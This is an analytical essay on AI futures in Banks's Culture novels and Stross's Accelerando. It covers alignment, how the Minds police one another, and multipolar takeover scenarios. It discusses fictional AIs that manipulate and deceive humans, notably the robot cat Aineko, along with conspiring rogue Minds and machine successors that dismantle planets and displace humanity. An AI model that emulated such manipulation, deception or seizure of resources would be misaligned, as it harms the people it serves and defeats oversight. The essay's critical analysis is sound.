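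Reputation restrains them a little. The *Grey Area*, another ship in the novel, reads people's minds without permission, mostly to find those guilty of massacres. No law forbids this, but other ships find it disgusting. They avoid the *Grey Area* and call it *Meatfucker* instead of its chosen name. It continues anyway, and the Gang still finds work for it. Shunning hurts only those who want company, and it can't be used against a plotter nobody has identified. The *Attitude Adjuster* destroys itself out of guilt, with most of a war fleet around it. Its conscience, which its designers presumably gave it, punishes it more than other ships do.

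### Where the kindness comes from

When an interviewer asked Banks whether gods would really be like the Minds, he answered, "If we're lucky." Jacobs quotes the exchange, which fairly reflects how little Banks explained about why the Minds are good.

Trade can't explain why the Minds keep thirty trillion people in comfort, so they must simply want to. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), one reader suggested that Minds would keep humans around for the same reason that a rich country trades with a poor one, since both gain even if the rich country is better at making everything. Another reader replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year and a human can make one of either. If the human is there anyway, the Mind may as well accept the extra widget. But if the same matter could have gone into a second Mind, the two Minds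 could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets between them, about twice what a Mind and a human can make.

Banks says that other AIs design each new AI within broad limits. A Culture AI has to want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and it has to find its own thinking rewarding, but Banks doesn't list kindness as a requirement. He thought it quite possible that AIs would agree to help with the aims of the civilisation that made them, and that their designers might be able to encourage this.

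In Banks's novels, a sufficiently advanced civilisation can Sublime, which means leaving the physical universe for a state of pure energy in other dimensions. An AI built without cultural bias does so almost at once. The Minds stay because their makers have given them some of the Culture's outlook, and Banks told Roberts that the Culture thinks it would be selfish to leave while there is good to do.

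This rule is very convenient because it removes most of the threat from the AI that people have most reason to fear, one that cares nothing about them and stays because it has a use for the same matter and energy. In Banks's universe, such an AI usually loses interest in matter. Nothing known about real machines suggests that they would do the same.

Banks also didn't explain how the first AIs came to have the right outlook. He wrote in 1994 that the Culture's formation had been troubled and that the story was too complicated to tell, and in 2010 he said he had never worked out how much conflict there was in its history. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* offers "value lock-in" as an explanation, meaning that the founding Minds fixed their own values in all their successors. A commenter replied that every civilisation has to lock in something, even if it's only "live and let live", because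 otherwise a cult bent on exterminating everyone else may eventually destroy it. That seems right to me, but it makes the founders' choice of values, which Banks left out, even more important.

### What stops a takeover

Banks mostly uses the Minds' tastes to explain why none of them takes over. A machine that copied itself until it had used up the universe would have nothing left to discover, and AIs that love discovery would think the idea mad and, worse, boring. Such replicators occasionally appear, probably by accident, and better-rounded minds deal with them, ideally by adjusting their software and befriending them. But a single Mind with different tastes would be enough to cause trouble. The others could probably stop it, provided that no Mind can make itself far cleverer than its peers.

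Yudkowsky attacked this point in the discussion below his essay. He asked why, if greater intelligence was so easy to reach, neither the Culture nor the Idirans used it to win their war. He thought Banks had added Subliming to the series later, and he refused to count *Excession* as part of it. Another reader called Subliming a big literary dodge of the problem of AIs that improve themselves. Subliming does explain why the remaining powers are roughly equal, since any that become much more advanced tend to leave. But Banks's explanation, that the strongest minds don't want to stay, is easier to doubt than the invented physics Vinge used for a similar result.

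The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins*, thinks the Culture is a kind of replicator. Societies used to spread their cultures by organising armies, farms and governments better than their neighbours did. Once technology has solved those problems for everyone, he argues, the most contagious culture wins. The Culture spreads through Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations and intervenes on behalf of whichever side shares its values, including its belief in the rights of machines. Its citizens think they are only helping, but they also need to help, because only good works give their easy lives a purpose. Heath compares them to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet. He thinks this need for purpose explains why the Idiran War caused 851.4 billion casualties, since defeat would have taken away either side's reason for living.

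Banks had a reply in his essay, where he wrote that the Culture doesn't encourage immigration, because that looks too much like colonialism, and that Contact tries not to turn other societies into miniature Cultures. Heath would call this self-deception, and he can quote a character in *Use of Weapons* who says that the Culture wants other people to be like it. One of Heath's readers made a better objection, that every society tries to reproduce itself, so the comparison with the Borg fits them all. Even so, Heath has noticed that although Banks removed most of the competition among the Minds, it reappears between civilisations.

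### Eccentrics and rogues

Banks accepted that some AIs would turn out badly. The Culture offers them a redesign carried out with their cooperation, a more limited role, or exile under supervision. Ships that are merely odd are called Eccentrics, and other ships monitor them. One such monitor is following the Eccentric *Sleeper Service* but loses it when it suddenly accelerates.

*The Culture novels as a dystopia* points out that, in *Excession*, the Culture destroys the rare Mind that goes fully rogue. It infers that the Minds have not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI want what its makers intend, and that they can't or won't inspect one another for bad intentions in advance. If so, they keep order by strength and surveillance. A commenter suggested that a Mind probably can align any system somewhat less intelligent than itself, but not another Mind. The plot of *Excession* fits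 that suggestion well, since only a couple of suspicious ships detect the conspirators among their colleagues.

Heath says the slap-drone makes criminal justice unnecessary, and so removes one of the main functions of the state. It works on humans because it is always present and they can't overpower it, but it wouldn't work on Minds. Only another Mind could guard a Mind, and the guard might be part of the conspiracy. The Minds therefore still need something like a police force, and the closest thing they have in *Excession* is a committee whose members include the conspirators.

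### Whether the humans matter

Humans have no work to do on a starship, and Banks described their status there as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska quotes the critic David Pattie as saying that the Minds play out the main plot of *Excession* over the humans' heads.

Yudkowsky called Banks "the one to beat" among writers of science-fictional utopias, and several heads of AI companies have since praised the novels. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complains that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have defeated the White Witch alone and leaves the four children with nothing important to do. In his view, humans in the Culture need to be needed, but the Minds don't need them. Good works don't solve this, he argues,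 because a Mind would do them better and faster, and one day there may be nobody left to rescue. He would rather let people grow gradually into Minds themselves, or keep superintelligences out of their way. He also saw the problem as a reason not to make the first superintelligence conscious.

Banks conceded much of this in advance. In *Consider Phlebas*, the urge not to feel useless is the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from its own resources. He told Roberts that, at its worst, Contact resembles the lady of the manor taking a basket of food to the village poor, though he thought that still better than nothing. People in the Culture make music because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. Some have their personalities transcribed into AIs, so the way up that Yudkowsky wanted is at least partly open. A commenter on the hostile reading added that a Culture in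 which humans made the final decisions could not have won the Idiran War. He said he would let a chess program choose his moves if his life depended on beating Kasparov.

That defence requires the Minds to be good judges, but they judge outsiders less well than their own citizens. Jacobs calls the Culture liberalism on the largest possible scale, with all the power in the Minds' hands. They designed its language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think, and they supervise its entertainments. In the history behind *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly promotes equality among the Chelgrians, outsiders who live under a strict caste system, and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Jacobs infers that the Minds' power is largely a power of control over people they have already shaped. Banks told Roberts, about the same case, that nobody gets it right every time, that the Culture admitted its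 mistake, and that the result goes into its statistics and makes later interventions safer. This is a reasonable defence of a policy, but it doesn't remove Jacobs's worry, because citizens who have spoken the Minds' language since childhood are poorly placed to notice if the Minds are wrong about them.

*Artificial intelligences and political organization* (Rumpala, 2012) compares the novels with anarchist thought and concludes that the problems they raise in a way go beyond it. Anarchists have traditionally wanted to get rid of rulers who force people to obey. The Minds seldom force a citizen to do anything, and anyone who dislikes the arrangement can leave. But the Minds run the air, the factories and the transport. Although citizens can vote, a majority that wanted to overrule its Orbital's Mind would have to ask that Mind to carry out the decision.

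## Charles Stross's Accelerando: companies become living species, 1998 to 2005

Banks's Minds can ignore property because the Culture has plenty of everything. *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) starts in a world where almost everything has an owner, including songs, ideas and copied brains, and its machines gain power by becoming owners themselves. They do this through company law, which lets a company hold property, sign contracts and sue even though it isn't human. Stross imagines what might follow once companies no longer need people to do any of this.

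### Nine stories and no awakening

*Asimov's Science Fiction* magazine first published *Accelerando* as nine separate stories. According to the publication history at the front of the novel, the first, "Lobsters", appeared in June 2001 and the last, "Survivor", in December 2004. Ace published the whole book on 5 July 2005. In May 2026 Stross, posting on Hacker News as cstross, said that he wrote "Lobsters" in 1998 and that it came out in 2002. The writing date is plausible, since his acknowledgments mention five years of work, but the publication date is a year too late. In 2025 he said on the forum LessWrong that he had written the stories between 1998 and 2003. That fits too, because by November 2003 he was already announcing the book for July 2005 in an online discussion, *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Stross, 2003). Forecasters could read the opening from 2001, and the 2005 edition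 carried a licence that let anyone copy the whole novel for free.

Stross called the three parts "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", and the machines take decades to go from clever to incomprehensible. The plot follows the inventor Manfred Macx, his daughter Amber and his grandson Sirhan. News bulletins appear between scenes. Many open with a greeting such as "Welcome to the fourth decade" and then cover population, scandals, wars and the computing power of the solar system. The gaps between chapters are irregular. The second story takes place only three years after the first, and the bulletins skip from the sixth decade to the eighth, although *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* (2025), a LessWrong post that collects these bulletins, puts a decade between chapters.

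No chapter of Accelerando has a machine wake up and take charge. Stross dates the bulletin for the ninth decade to a gigasecond (about 32 years) after the singularity, then writes that nobody is sure when the singularity happened, or whether it did. Magazine publication probably encouraged him to spread the upheaval across the stories instead of saving it for one, since each story had to work alone. The bulletins also let him avoid Vinge's difficulty with superhuman characters. The people in the scenes stay fairly close to human, and the minds beyond them appear mostly as statistics.

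Some of those statistics stand up to checking. In "Lobsters", women give birth to 50,000 babies a day, while factories make 250,000 circuit boards, each with about a tenth of the computing power in the lowest estimate for a human brain. That makes 25,000 brains' worth of silicon a day against 50,000 new brains. Stross later has the number of processors doubling every fourteen months, so the silicon made each day should match the new brains in fourteen months, as the narrator predicts. The birth figure is far too low, as about 360,000 babies were actually born each day, but with steady doubling, correcting it delays the crossover by only a little over three years.

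By the fourth decade the doubling time has fallen to twenty million seconds, or less than eight months. Doubling every fourteen months multiplies computing power by nearly 400 in a decade, and the faster rate multiplies it by about 56,000. The figures aren't all consistent, though. The second story's narrator credits each newborn brain with roughly twenty million times the computing power of the lower bound in the first.

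One commenter on the LessWrong post compared the book with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Running an algorithm is enough to wake the Blight in Vinge's novel, while in *Accelerando* a whole society passes beyond human understanding because it has so much hardware. Much of the disagreement between forecasters of one AI and forecasters of many is about whether algorithms or hardware are the bottleneck. A single group can keep an algorithm secret but would struggle to control every chip factory and asteroid, so anyone who thinks hardware is the bottleneck has more reason to expect several powers.

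### Lobsters who want a contract

"Lobsters" opens in Amsterdam, where Manfred lives by giving ideas away. He patents his inventions and signs the patents over to a free foundation, and people who have profited from him pay for his hotels and flights. In *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (2021), an academic study of the novel, Marszalski traces the arrangement to Robert Levin's term *agalmics*, the study of how people produce and share goods that aren't scarce. Levin's example is a programmer who gives away source code and gets users who report the bugs. Manfred's reputation serves as money. It trades on public exchanges, and in the second story it drops twenty points in two hours during a general panic.

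A stranger with a heavy Russian accent phones Manfred and asks for help defecting. The caller is a group of California spiny lobsters. Researchers had uploaded their nervous systems one neuron at a time, and the copies absorbed an expert system, broke into the website of a Moscow software users' group and escaped. They want to get as far from humans as possible. Manfred suggests posting their minds on a file-sharing network, where nobody could delete them. They refuse because they would lose their autonomy.

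The lobsters are also afraid of copyright lawyers. They taught themselves English from children's television because commercial translation software came with licences, and its owner might have had a claim on part of their minds. They tell Manfred that no cereal company can repossess a human's small intestine for digesting unlicensed food. An upload has no such protection because it is legally somebody's software.

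Manfred knows an investor, Bob Franklin, who needs a crew for an automatic factory on a comet, too far from Earth for remote control. Franklin assumes he'll buy the rights to the lobsters from the laboratory. Manfred says Franklin must give them a contract of employment instead, and can insist on this because that morning he patented the use of lobster-derived spacecraft pilots. Franklin objects that they are a ten-million-neuron network with a grammar engine attached, and perhaps not sentient. Manfred replies that people will one day say the same about an uploaded Bob Franklin, and that the first case will set the precedent.

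The argument is a good one for persuading Franklin because it appeals to his self-interest and doesn't require anyone to prove that lobsters are conscious. It would do little to persuade someone who never expects to be uploaded. The laboratory's owner has a brain tumour, and so has good reason to care, but he still plans to give the Pentagon uploaded cats as bomb-guidance systems instead of paying tax.

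Stross drew on the same circle of thinkers as Hanson. Manfred calls the neuron-by-neuron procedure "the Moravec operation", another character has read Vinge, and Franklin specialises in "extropian investment fields". Stross's own explanation, on Hacker News, was that the direction of events was obvious in the late 1990s. In his acknowledgments he thanks Damien Broderick and Hannu Rajaniemi, among others, for commenting on early drafts, so Rajaniemi had read some of this material at least five years before *The Quantum Thief*.

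### A million companies without staff

The lobsters had to bargain for legal standing, but in the second story, "Troubadour", Manfred finds a way for software to get it without asking anyone. A lawyer acting for his estranged wife wakes him with questions about a company he has never heard of. He looks it up and finds that its regulations are computer code. Its president, secretary and chair are three other companies, which each own a third of its shares. There are over 16,000 companies like it, each with three directors and each a director of three others.

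The smallest web that fits this rule has four companies, each run and owned by the other three. Anyone who traces the owners keeps returning to the same four companies and never reaches a person.

A program can't normally own anything, because it is property, but a company can, because the law treats it as a person. If a company's rules are a program, then whatever the program decides to buy, sell or sign counts as the decision of a legal person. This doesn't require a parliament to grant rights to machines or a judge to rule on whether the program can think. Humans made it possible long before software existed, when they decided that a business could own things separately from the people behind it.

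At this stage the companies are still Manfred's tools. A root company issues orders, and each company passes them on to those it directs. Together they decide how to allocate resources, much as a central planning office would, while trading with the outside world through ordinary online exchanges. Manfred hopes to prove that a computer can plan an economy better than a market can, and he offers the system to Gianni Vittoria, a former Italian minister and professor of Marxist economics.

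Gianni admires it but turns it down. He says that in a planned economy planners have to give orders, and people resent orders even when they benefit from them. Markets are wasteful, but people feel free in them. He would rather take goods out of the economy as they become plentiful, since nobody pays for air, and he thinks uploaded minds shouldn't have to pay for processor time either. Miller and Drexler had designed their agoric systems around charging for processor time. In the rest of the novel, though, Stross's posthumans never have enough processors to make them free.

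### Lawsuits every sixteen seconds

Meanwhile somebody has begun filing a lawsuit against Manfred's companies every sixteen seconds, or 5,400 a day. Some plaintiffs allege age discrimination by companies that have no employees. One alleges that a company conspired with the prime minister of Japan to use orbital mind-control lasers to make a pet chihuahua bark. Manfred calculates that another day of this will overwhelm him and a week will overwhelm every court in the United States. His wife's lawyer admits that the idea came from an intern and that he doesn't really understand it himself.

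The attack copies a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a server more requests than it can answer. A program can write a lawsuit for almost nothing, but somebody has to read and answer each one, and a defendant who doesn't answer can lose by default. Legal personhood therefore exposes a company as much as it helps, because a program that can sue can also be sued.

Manfred escapes by selling control of the root company to a firm that belongs, through a shell company, to the Italian Communist Party's pension fund. Anyone who sues the network is now interfering with an Italian party of government. By then the network has grown to 1,048,575 companies, and he has given it the rights to a huge stock of twentieth-century music. The companies pass these rights around so fast that each song stays with one owner for about fifty milliseconds, so a court order that takes a day to arrive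 is nearly two million owners out of date. In the first story, pieces of the broken-up Microsoft use a similar defence, creating subsidiaries and swapping assets so quickly that the companies no longer exist when their tax bills come.

Nobody has to break the law or even be very clever for this to work. Courts and tax offices work only as fast as people can read, so they can't keep up with an opponent that changes its legal identity every few milliseconds. Manfred wants the web partly to protect the first AIs and uploaded people, but it would protect a harmful program just as well.

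### Who counts as a person

In "Tourist", the third story, Gianni campaigns for an Equal Rights Amendment that would let all intelligent beings vote and own property. He needs the support of the Franklin Collective, a group of people who take turns running the recorded fragments of the late Bob Franklin in their own brains. They oppose the amendment because it assumes that a person is one mind in one place. They ask whether a group like theirs should have a vote for each body or for each mind, and Manfred adds that nobody knows what happens to Franklin's rights if they stop running him. They agree only to consider a provisional arrangement. A society with many artificial minds would need to decide how to allot votes before its first election, because a candidate could otherwise win by copying supporters.

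To free Amber from her mother's custody, Manfred and his new partner send her a company registered in Yemen whose only purpose is to own slaves. Amber signs herself over to it. A trust fund owns the company, Amber is the trust's beneficiary, and the company's code makes it take instructions from her, so she controls the company that owns her. The company's constitution is "Turing-complete", meaning its rules can express any calculation a computer can perform.

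A company with rules like that could, in principle, contain a mind. Manfred's web already had money, property and directors, and lacked only a program with goals of its own. Stross gives the details in a bulletin. In the sixth decade, "an attack of self-aware corporations" ends humanity's dominance, after business law and brain-like computing combine to produce a new family of species that hunt one another across the network. A consortium of energy brokers has broken up the planet Mercury.

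### Why joining costs a person their mind

Speed now shuts people out of much more than the courts. According to the same bulletin, by the sixth decade some uploads have lived through only a few years, while others have lived through about a million subjective years. If the fastest had been running for ten years, they would have been thinking roughly 100,000 times as fast as a human. A person who took one second to answer their offer would have kept them waiting for what felt like more than a day. Prices could have changed many times by then, and it's hard to see why a fast trader would bother dealing with humans.

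By the eighth decade, Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism, and the last great trading empire, run from Hong Kong, has collapsed. The surviving humans later gather in cities that float in Saturn's atmosphere. A guide for new arrivals says the old human system, Economics 1.0, still operates there. Food, housing and monster trucks are free, and people pay for everything else. Saturn's society is richer than any in history but a backwater compared with its neighbours. According to the guide, signing a contract with anyone who uses Economics 2.0 is legal but stupid, as is giving bank details to the son of a Nigerian minister, while forming a limited company is a crime.

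People could try to catch up by uploading themselves to become faster, then making copies to do more at once. In a passage that Marszalski quotes, Sirhan explains that this isn't enough because the copies are still human and can't work well outside human limits. They need extensions, which break up the continuous story that a person experiences as a life. What remains is "a journal file of bid/request transactions between various agents". It is very efficient, but Sirhan doesn't think it is a conscious human being.

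A human being attends to a few things at a time and remembers decisions as events in one person's life. That kind of memory is no use in an economy that rewards thousands of simultaneous bids. Such an economy would favour a mind that split into separate bidders, each with its own small task, and kept only the accounts. The accounts might record perfectly what the mind had done, but no one would be left who remembered doing it.

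By the third story, software agents in Manfred's glasses already do much of his thinking. When a teenage mugger called Jack steals the glasses, Manfred can't remember who he is. Jack, wearing them, introduces himself as Manfred and tries to sell lobsters to a church. In *Accelerando (2005)*, a Hacker News discussion opened by the user eamag in May 2026, one reader compared the glasses to current AI agents and Manfred's collapse to people losing skills they have handed over to software.

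Stross never makes clear exactly what Economics 2.0 is. In the bulletin, it is a set of "deterministic resource allocation algorithms", which sounds like planning, but Sirhan's bids and requests sound like a market. It may be both, since Manfred's companies planned among themselves and traded with outsiders. The entry requirement matters more to the humans than the exact design.

Marszalski holds that an economy exists to satisfy people's needs, so he finds Economics 2.0 dystopian however rich it is. He compares it with Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution", which warns that competition among artificial minds may leave no room for human-like ones. Bostrom lists some of what would disappear, including humour, love, games and dancing, none of which helps a mind compete. Marszalski doesn't claim that Stross or Bostrom took the idea from the other.

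### Taking the planets apart

The demand for planets comes from a shortage of accessible matter for computing. Stross measures progress in MIPS per gram, the millions of instructions per second that the solar system performs for each gram of its planets. The figure passes 1 in the fourth decade and levels off at about 1,000 in the fifth. Nearly all the matter lies beneath the planets' surfaces, so anyone who wants much more computing power has to dig the planets up.

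Posthumans and companies turn Mercury into a cloud of small solar-powered computers, then do the same to Venus, Mars and the Moon. The clouds form shells around the sun, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Manfred proposes this in a bar in the first story, where it sounds like drunken enthusiasm. The shells hold about a thousandth of the planets' mass when their computing power reaches 10^42 MIPS, a billion times the total in the fourth decade. That increase takes thirty doublings, or nineteen years at the fourth decade's pace, which roughly matches the book's dates.

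In the ninth decade the Vile Offspring, the minds that now occupy the inner solar system, are preparing to recycle Earth to fill a gap in their shells. The half-built shells already block so much sunlight that plants are dying. The latest generation is less openly hostile than earlier ones, and nothing in the bulletins suggests that it hates anybody, but humans live on material it can use. As with Banks's Minds, the Offspring have no reason to keep humans for trade, and humans cannot threaten them. Most people who understand this are trying to leave.

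People who gave up their human minds to join Economics 2.0 aren't safe either. By this point the system is itself going out of date, because an arms race forces it to keep changing.

The Offspring also simulate historical people, apparently to explore every possible human experience, and then transmit them to Saturn, where charities give them bodies. According to the guide for new arrivals, possible motives include history, entertainment, revenge and "economic forgery", but nobody knows. The guide also doesn't specify how many Offspring there are or how they deal with one another, so a refugee could hardly tell whether many rival minds or a single ruler had taken the planets.

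### The cat's version

Taken at face value, the ending is fairly mild. Humans have settled around a brown dwarf, a dim failed star that the great minds don't want, and they trade with other colonies through wormholes. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* presented the novel as about the most optimistic multipolar world that seemed coherent without a friendly superintelligence to set permanent safeguards.

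Stross disagreed in the comments. He wrote that the narrator is Aineko, the Macx family's robot cat, an AI that has learned to manipulate people by looking like a pet. The survivors in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for reasons of its own. He said human minds can't last in that future because their successors outcompete them, and most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter. Commenting on Hacker News as cstross, he added that nobody should call the book pro-AI, since it ends with humanity extinct except as simulations or memories in something "arguably not alive". The LessWrong post's author admitted missing or forgetting the point about Aineko.

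The early chapters support Stross's claim about the manipulation. Aineko, whose name Stross adapted from Sony's robot dog Aibo to mean "AI cat", has Manfred's encryption keys and secretly copies a message from aliens. Manfred sends the cat to help Amber join him in Paris, but it talks her into going to Jupiter instead, although the instructions in the parcel warn her not to trust it. In the final chapter, it walks up to a frightened child called Manni and promises not to hurt him. The narration also fits his account, since the bulletins address the reader as "human" and later as "little tapeworm", which would be odd from a human narrator.

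His claim about the eighth chapter is harder to match with the text. The bulletin there gives a human population of six billion, down from about eleven billion in the previous chapter, or sixty billion including copies and simulations. That is a terrible loss, but most people with bodies still live on Earth. Earth's later destruction could account for the rest.

If Stross is right about the last chapter, a single AI decides everything that happens to its characters, which makes that AI very like a singleton. The characters think they belong to one of many small human societies scattered among the stars.

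## Does Accelerando's economy hold together? Objections from 2005 to 2026

If Aineko made up the last chapter, it doesn't have to make economic sense. But most people who argue about the novel's economy take the story at face value, and a forecaster who hopes to learn from it has to do the same.

*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* is the most direct attempt to learn from the novel. It says that many people who expect a slow takeoff picture only its early years, while events still make sense to a human. They assume that defensive technology and a balance of power will keep something like a normal economy going, but have no clear idea what would end the period in which anyone can release an uncontrolled superintelligence. The post considers such a world unlikely, but its author wanted somebody to write out its whole history and realised that Stross more or less had.

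The post accepts much of that history. If many powers keep competing, the broad course of events in the novel still seems fairly reasonable, and companies could probably just about build most of the first chapter's technology today. Stross had no political outcome to promote, but having to tell a story that people could follow was still a source of bias. The post's author doesn't believe that ordinary humans would survive as well as they do in the book, or that nobody would try to seize all the matter within reach, and also complains that Stross never addresses what happens to living standards once all the matter has an owner.

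### Why the cleverest minds stay at home

Stross explains in the sixth chapter why advanced minds don't spread across the galaxy. Amber and her crew, travelling as uploads in a starship the size of a drink can, have passed through an alien communications device called a router. They have reached a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested computing shells like the one the Vile Offspring are building around the sun, but its builders have gone. Amber's boyfriend Pierre reports that bandwidth and matter are scarce there, and that anyone who moves too far away takes a long time to catch up on gossip. Crewmate Su Ang thinks this is why no aliens ever visited Earth. Minds like these grow too big and complex to travel, because any ship they could launch would be far too small to hold them.

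Anyone who leaves also gives up whatever the same resources would have earned at home. In the fourth decade, the number of processors in the solar system doubles every twenty million seconds. Stross gives no figure for wealth, but if it grows at the same rate, the loss is large. Amber's ship takes nearly seven years to travel three light-years, and a report of what it finds would take another three to come back. In those ten years, or about 316 million seconds, money left at home would double nearly sixteen times and grow about 56,000-fold. An expedition that returned a thousand times its cost would leave its backers with less than a fiftieth of what they could have made at home. To break even with staying, a voyage has to return 2^(T/D) times its cost, where T is the time until it pays off and D is the doubling time at home.

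That figure depends on D staying short, which it can't do by the novel's own numbers. When the shells around the sun reach 10^42 MIPS, they contain about a thousandth of the planets' mass. Converting the rest into the same machinery would multiply their power by about a thousand, or ten more doublings. At twenty million seconds per doubling, the matter would run out in just over six years.

In practice the conversion would have to be far slower, because most of the mass is in the gas giants, which take thousands of years to dismantle according to a later bulletin. If the ten doublings take a thousand years, the doubling time D is a century, and the same ten-year voyage has to return only about 7% more than it cost. Better processors could sustain growth for a while, but by the eighth decade the matter of the inner planets is already approaching one bit per atom.

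Staying at home therefore makes sense during the boom but not for long afterwards. Pierre meets an old chatbot that claims to have outlived its original star. If so, its makers had plenty of time to reconsider staying at home.

Delay is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't shrink when growth slows. A mind that thinks 100,000 times as fast as a human would experience a ten-year voyage as a million years. One commenter on the LessWrong post recalled similar reasoning from the novel, in which the whole economy would have changed a billion times before a probe reached another star. But the alien brain is half a light-hour across, so a message from one edge to the other would seem to the same mind to take nearly six years. Its inhabitants must either put up with long delays already or have split into many local economies, and the inhabitants on the outer edge would lose less by leaving.

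The same commenter didn't believe the novel's answer either, and described how even very impatient minds could profit from distant planets. Even if no trader cares about anything more than a second ahead, a trader might still buy a contract to sell a second later to another trader, who wants it for the same reason. The last contract in the chain is a claim on the planets, so the planets have a price today. In the same way, a seventy-year-old can sensibly buy a share in a forest that nobody will cut for fifty years, because somebody younger will buy it from her.

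This answers the point about impatience but doesn't change the arithmetic. If wealth at home doubles every twenty million seconds, a claim that will be worth 56,000 units in ten years is worth one unit now. The chain also works only if somebody will honour the last contract, however often the economy's rules have changed by then. Aineko considers every deal in Economics 2.0 untrustworthy, since each depends on the desires and experiences of the parties. The crew's most useful contact among the aliens is the Slug, a financial instrument that has defaulted on its debts and disguised itself as an extinct creature to hide from its creditors. In an economy like that, a title to somebody else's planets might well be worthless, but a mind that wanted the planets and couldn't trust the title would have more reason to take them itself.

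### The lobsters did leave

Peter McCluskey raised a simpler objection in 2005, long before the LessWrong debate. He could easily imagine the smartest beings staying close to the most popular places, but he complained that Stross doesn't explain why the many moderately intelligent beings with little attachment to the solar system, perhaps including the lobsters, fail to colonise the galaxy.

Many of the novel's minds do set out on interstellar journeys. In the last chapter, *Survivor*, Stross (2005) mentions lobster-built starships that swept out past the comets, recording what they found around unoccupied brown dwarfs and leaving programmable matter behind. Humans followed, and less than two centuries after the family emigrated, they have scattered across a hundred light-years. A version of Amber has joined an expedition to the edge of the observable universe that isn't due back for more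 than 300 billion years, a trip that requires great patience. Even the Vile Offspring send a starship to fetch something from the router.

The post calls it absurd that nobody in the book sends out a self-copying probe, but somebody evidently did. The routers copy themselves and spread from one brown dwarf to the next, and they were there before any of the human characters arrived.

All this travel makes McCluskey's question harder for Stross to answer. If many minds can leave and want to, he needs another reason why so much of the galaxy is still unclaimed. He says that civilisations which convert everything around their home star eventually collapse, leaving dead Matrioshka brains scattered through space. This explanation works only if every such civilisation collapses, because a single survivor could spread into the space the others left. But in the same passage Stross mentions distant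 galaxy-sized intelligences, so at least some civilisations seem to have avoided collapse.

### One expansionist would be enough

The LessWrong post's main objection to the ending is that one group bent on taking everything would be enough to finish off the humans, who could hardly defend a brown dwarf against it. By the eighth decade the solar system has about a thousand nonhuman intelligent species. If each had a 1% chance of producing such a group, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. At 0.1% each, it would be only 37%. These percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the species decide independently. They may not, since the same need for bandwidth could keep them all at home. But that need would have to restrain every species, including the moderately intelligent ones, for whom bandwidth matters least.

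A defender of the novel could answer that its humans live where nobody else wants to. Brown dwarfs are cold, and the ones the humans settle are short of metals. Those drawbacks give an expansionist good reason to take them last, but probably not to leave them alone forever, and Stross's humans have held theirs for only a couple of centuries.

In the novel, defence also keeps up with attack, as many forecasters of a multipolar future hope it will. In the fifth decade, a million outbreaks of runaway self-copying machines threaten Earth, and a planetary immune system built out of the World Health Organization contains them all. On Saturn, owning unlimited self-copying machines is a crime.

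Both defences work because the defenders are close to the threat. Between stars, a probe travelling near the speed of light arrives only shortly after the news of its launch, so somebody would have to put defences around every star worth taking before the attacker got there. The defenders would have done most of the expanding themselves, and everyone else would have to trust them with the stars they held.

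Keeping humans alive as simulations would at least take little of the system's computing capacity. At 10^42 MIPS, the shells can run a billion civilisations as complex as the one that existed before the planets were dismantled, so a mind with a slight sentimental interest in the past could preserve one of them with a billionth of the capacity. For a time something like this happens, and a million simulated human civilisations flourish in a corner of the system. People with bodies require far more resources, because they need Earth or a substitute for it. In either case, humans survive only if some mind wants to preserve them and is strong enough to protect them. Banks assumed both about his Minds, but Stross gives no reason to assume either about the Vile Offspring.

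Stross himself reads the people of the last chapter as Aineko's simulations. On that reading, the objection disappears because there are no survivors to explain, but the ending is also no longer evidence for a reasonably nice takeoff. Someone who cites it as a picture of humans coping in a multipolar future is relying on an outcome that neither Stross nor the post's author believes.

### Free housing on Saturn

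Hanson argues that competition among copied workers drives their wages down towards the cost of running one more copy. This should also apply to Stross's uploads, who breed fast. Yet housing on Saturn is free, and in the last chapter Sirhan and his wife Rita live comfortably on an academic's stipend. The post's objection is that Stross ends the story before the end of what Hanson calls the dreamtime, the unusual period in which resources grow faster than the population. If nobody limits reproduction, living standards should fall back to subsistence once every piece of matter has an owner.

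The story may end too soon for that. Amber remembers her father's estimate that the solar system, converted entirely into computers, could hold about a hundred billion times Earth's population. Growing that much takes between 36 and 37 doublings. The uploads would fill the space in about 23 years if they doubled every twenty million seconds, but would need more than 900 years if they doubled every 25 years, as a fast-growing human population can. The humans around the brown dwarfs reproduce slowly and have many empty systems to move into, so they could well be comfortable after two centuries.

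Expansion only postpones the problem. Suppose people settle space in every direction at the speed of light, the fastest possible rate if wormhole exits have to travel there first. The settled volume grows with the cube of its radius, so its percentage growth rate falls as the radius increases. Once the radius passes about 385 light-years, the volume takes more than a century to double, so even a population that doubled only once a century would grow faster than its territory.

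Stross does show what he thinks comes afterwards, but among the aliens. In the ruins beyond the router, self-owning companies breed and copy one another, and they seize passing travellers to use as currency. A "corporate ghost" tells Amber that it banked her on arrival, as a stake in future trades in the human species. It also lies to her about where she is and how long she has been dead. This outcome is harsher than Hanson's, where uploads at least earn enough to keep running and would mostly be glad to exist.

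People who join Economics 2.0 give up whatever doesn't help them compete. At a party, even Sirhan, who hasn't joined, knows he'll soon run up an "existential debt" if he keeps making temporary copies of himself to handle the conversation. Competition does push minds towards subsistence in *Accelerando*, but the humans on Saturn and the brown dwarfs escape this because they stay out of the richer economy and own nothing of value to it.

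Their comfort also depends on a surplus. Many of the first colonists had given up human bodies and didn't want to waste resources on spinning habitats full of air. Those who insisted on living in the traditional way stayed dead, as stored recordings, for decades until the colonies grew rich enough to house them. If wealth per head had stopped growing, they might still be in storage.

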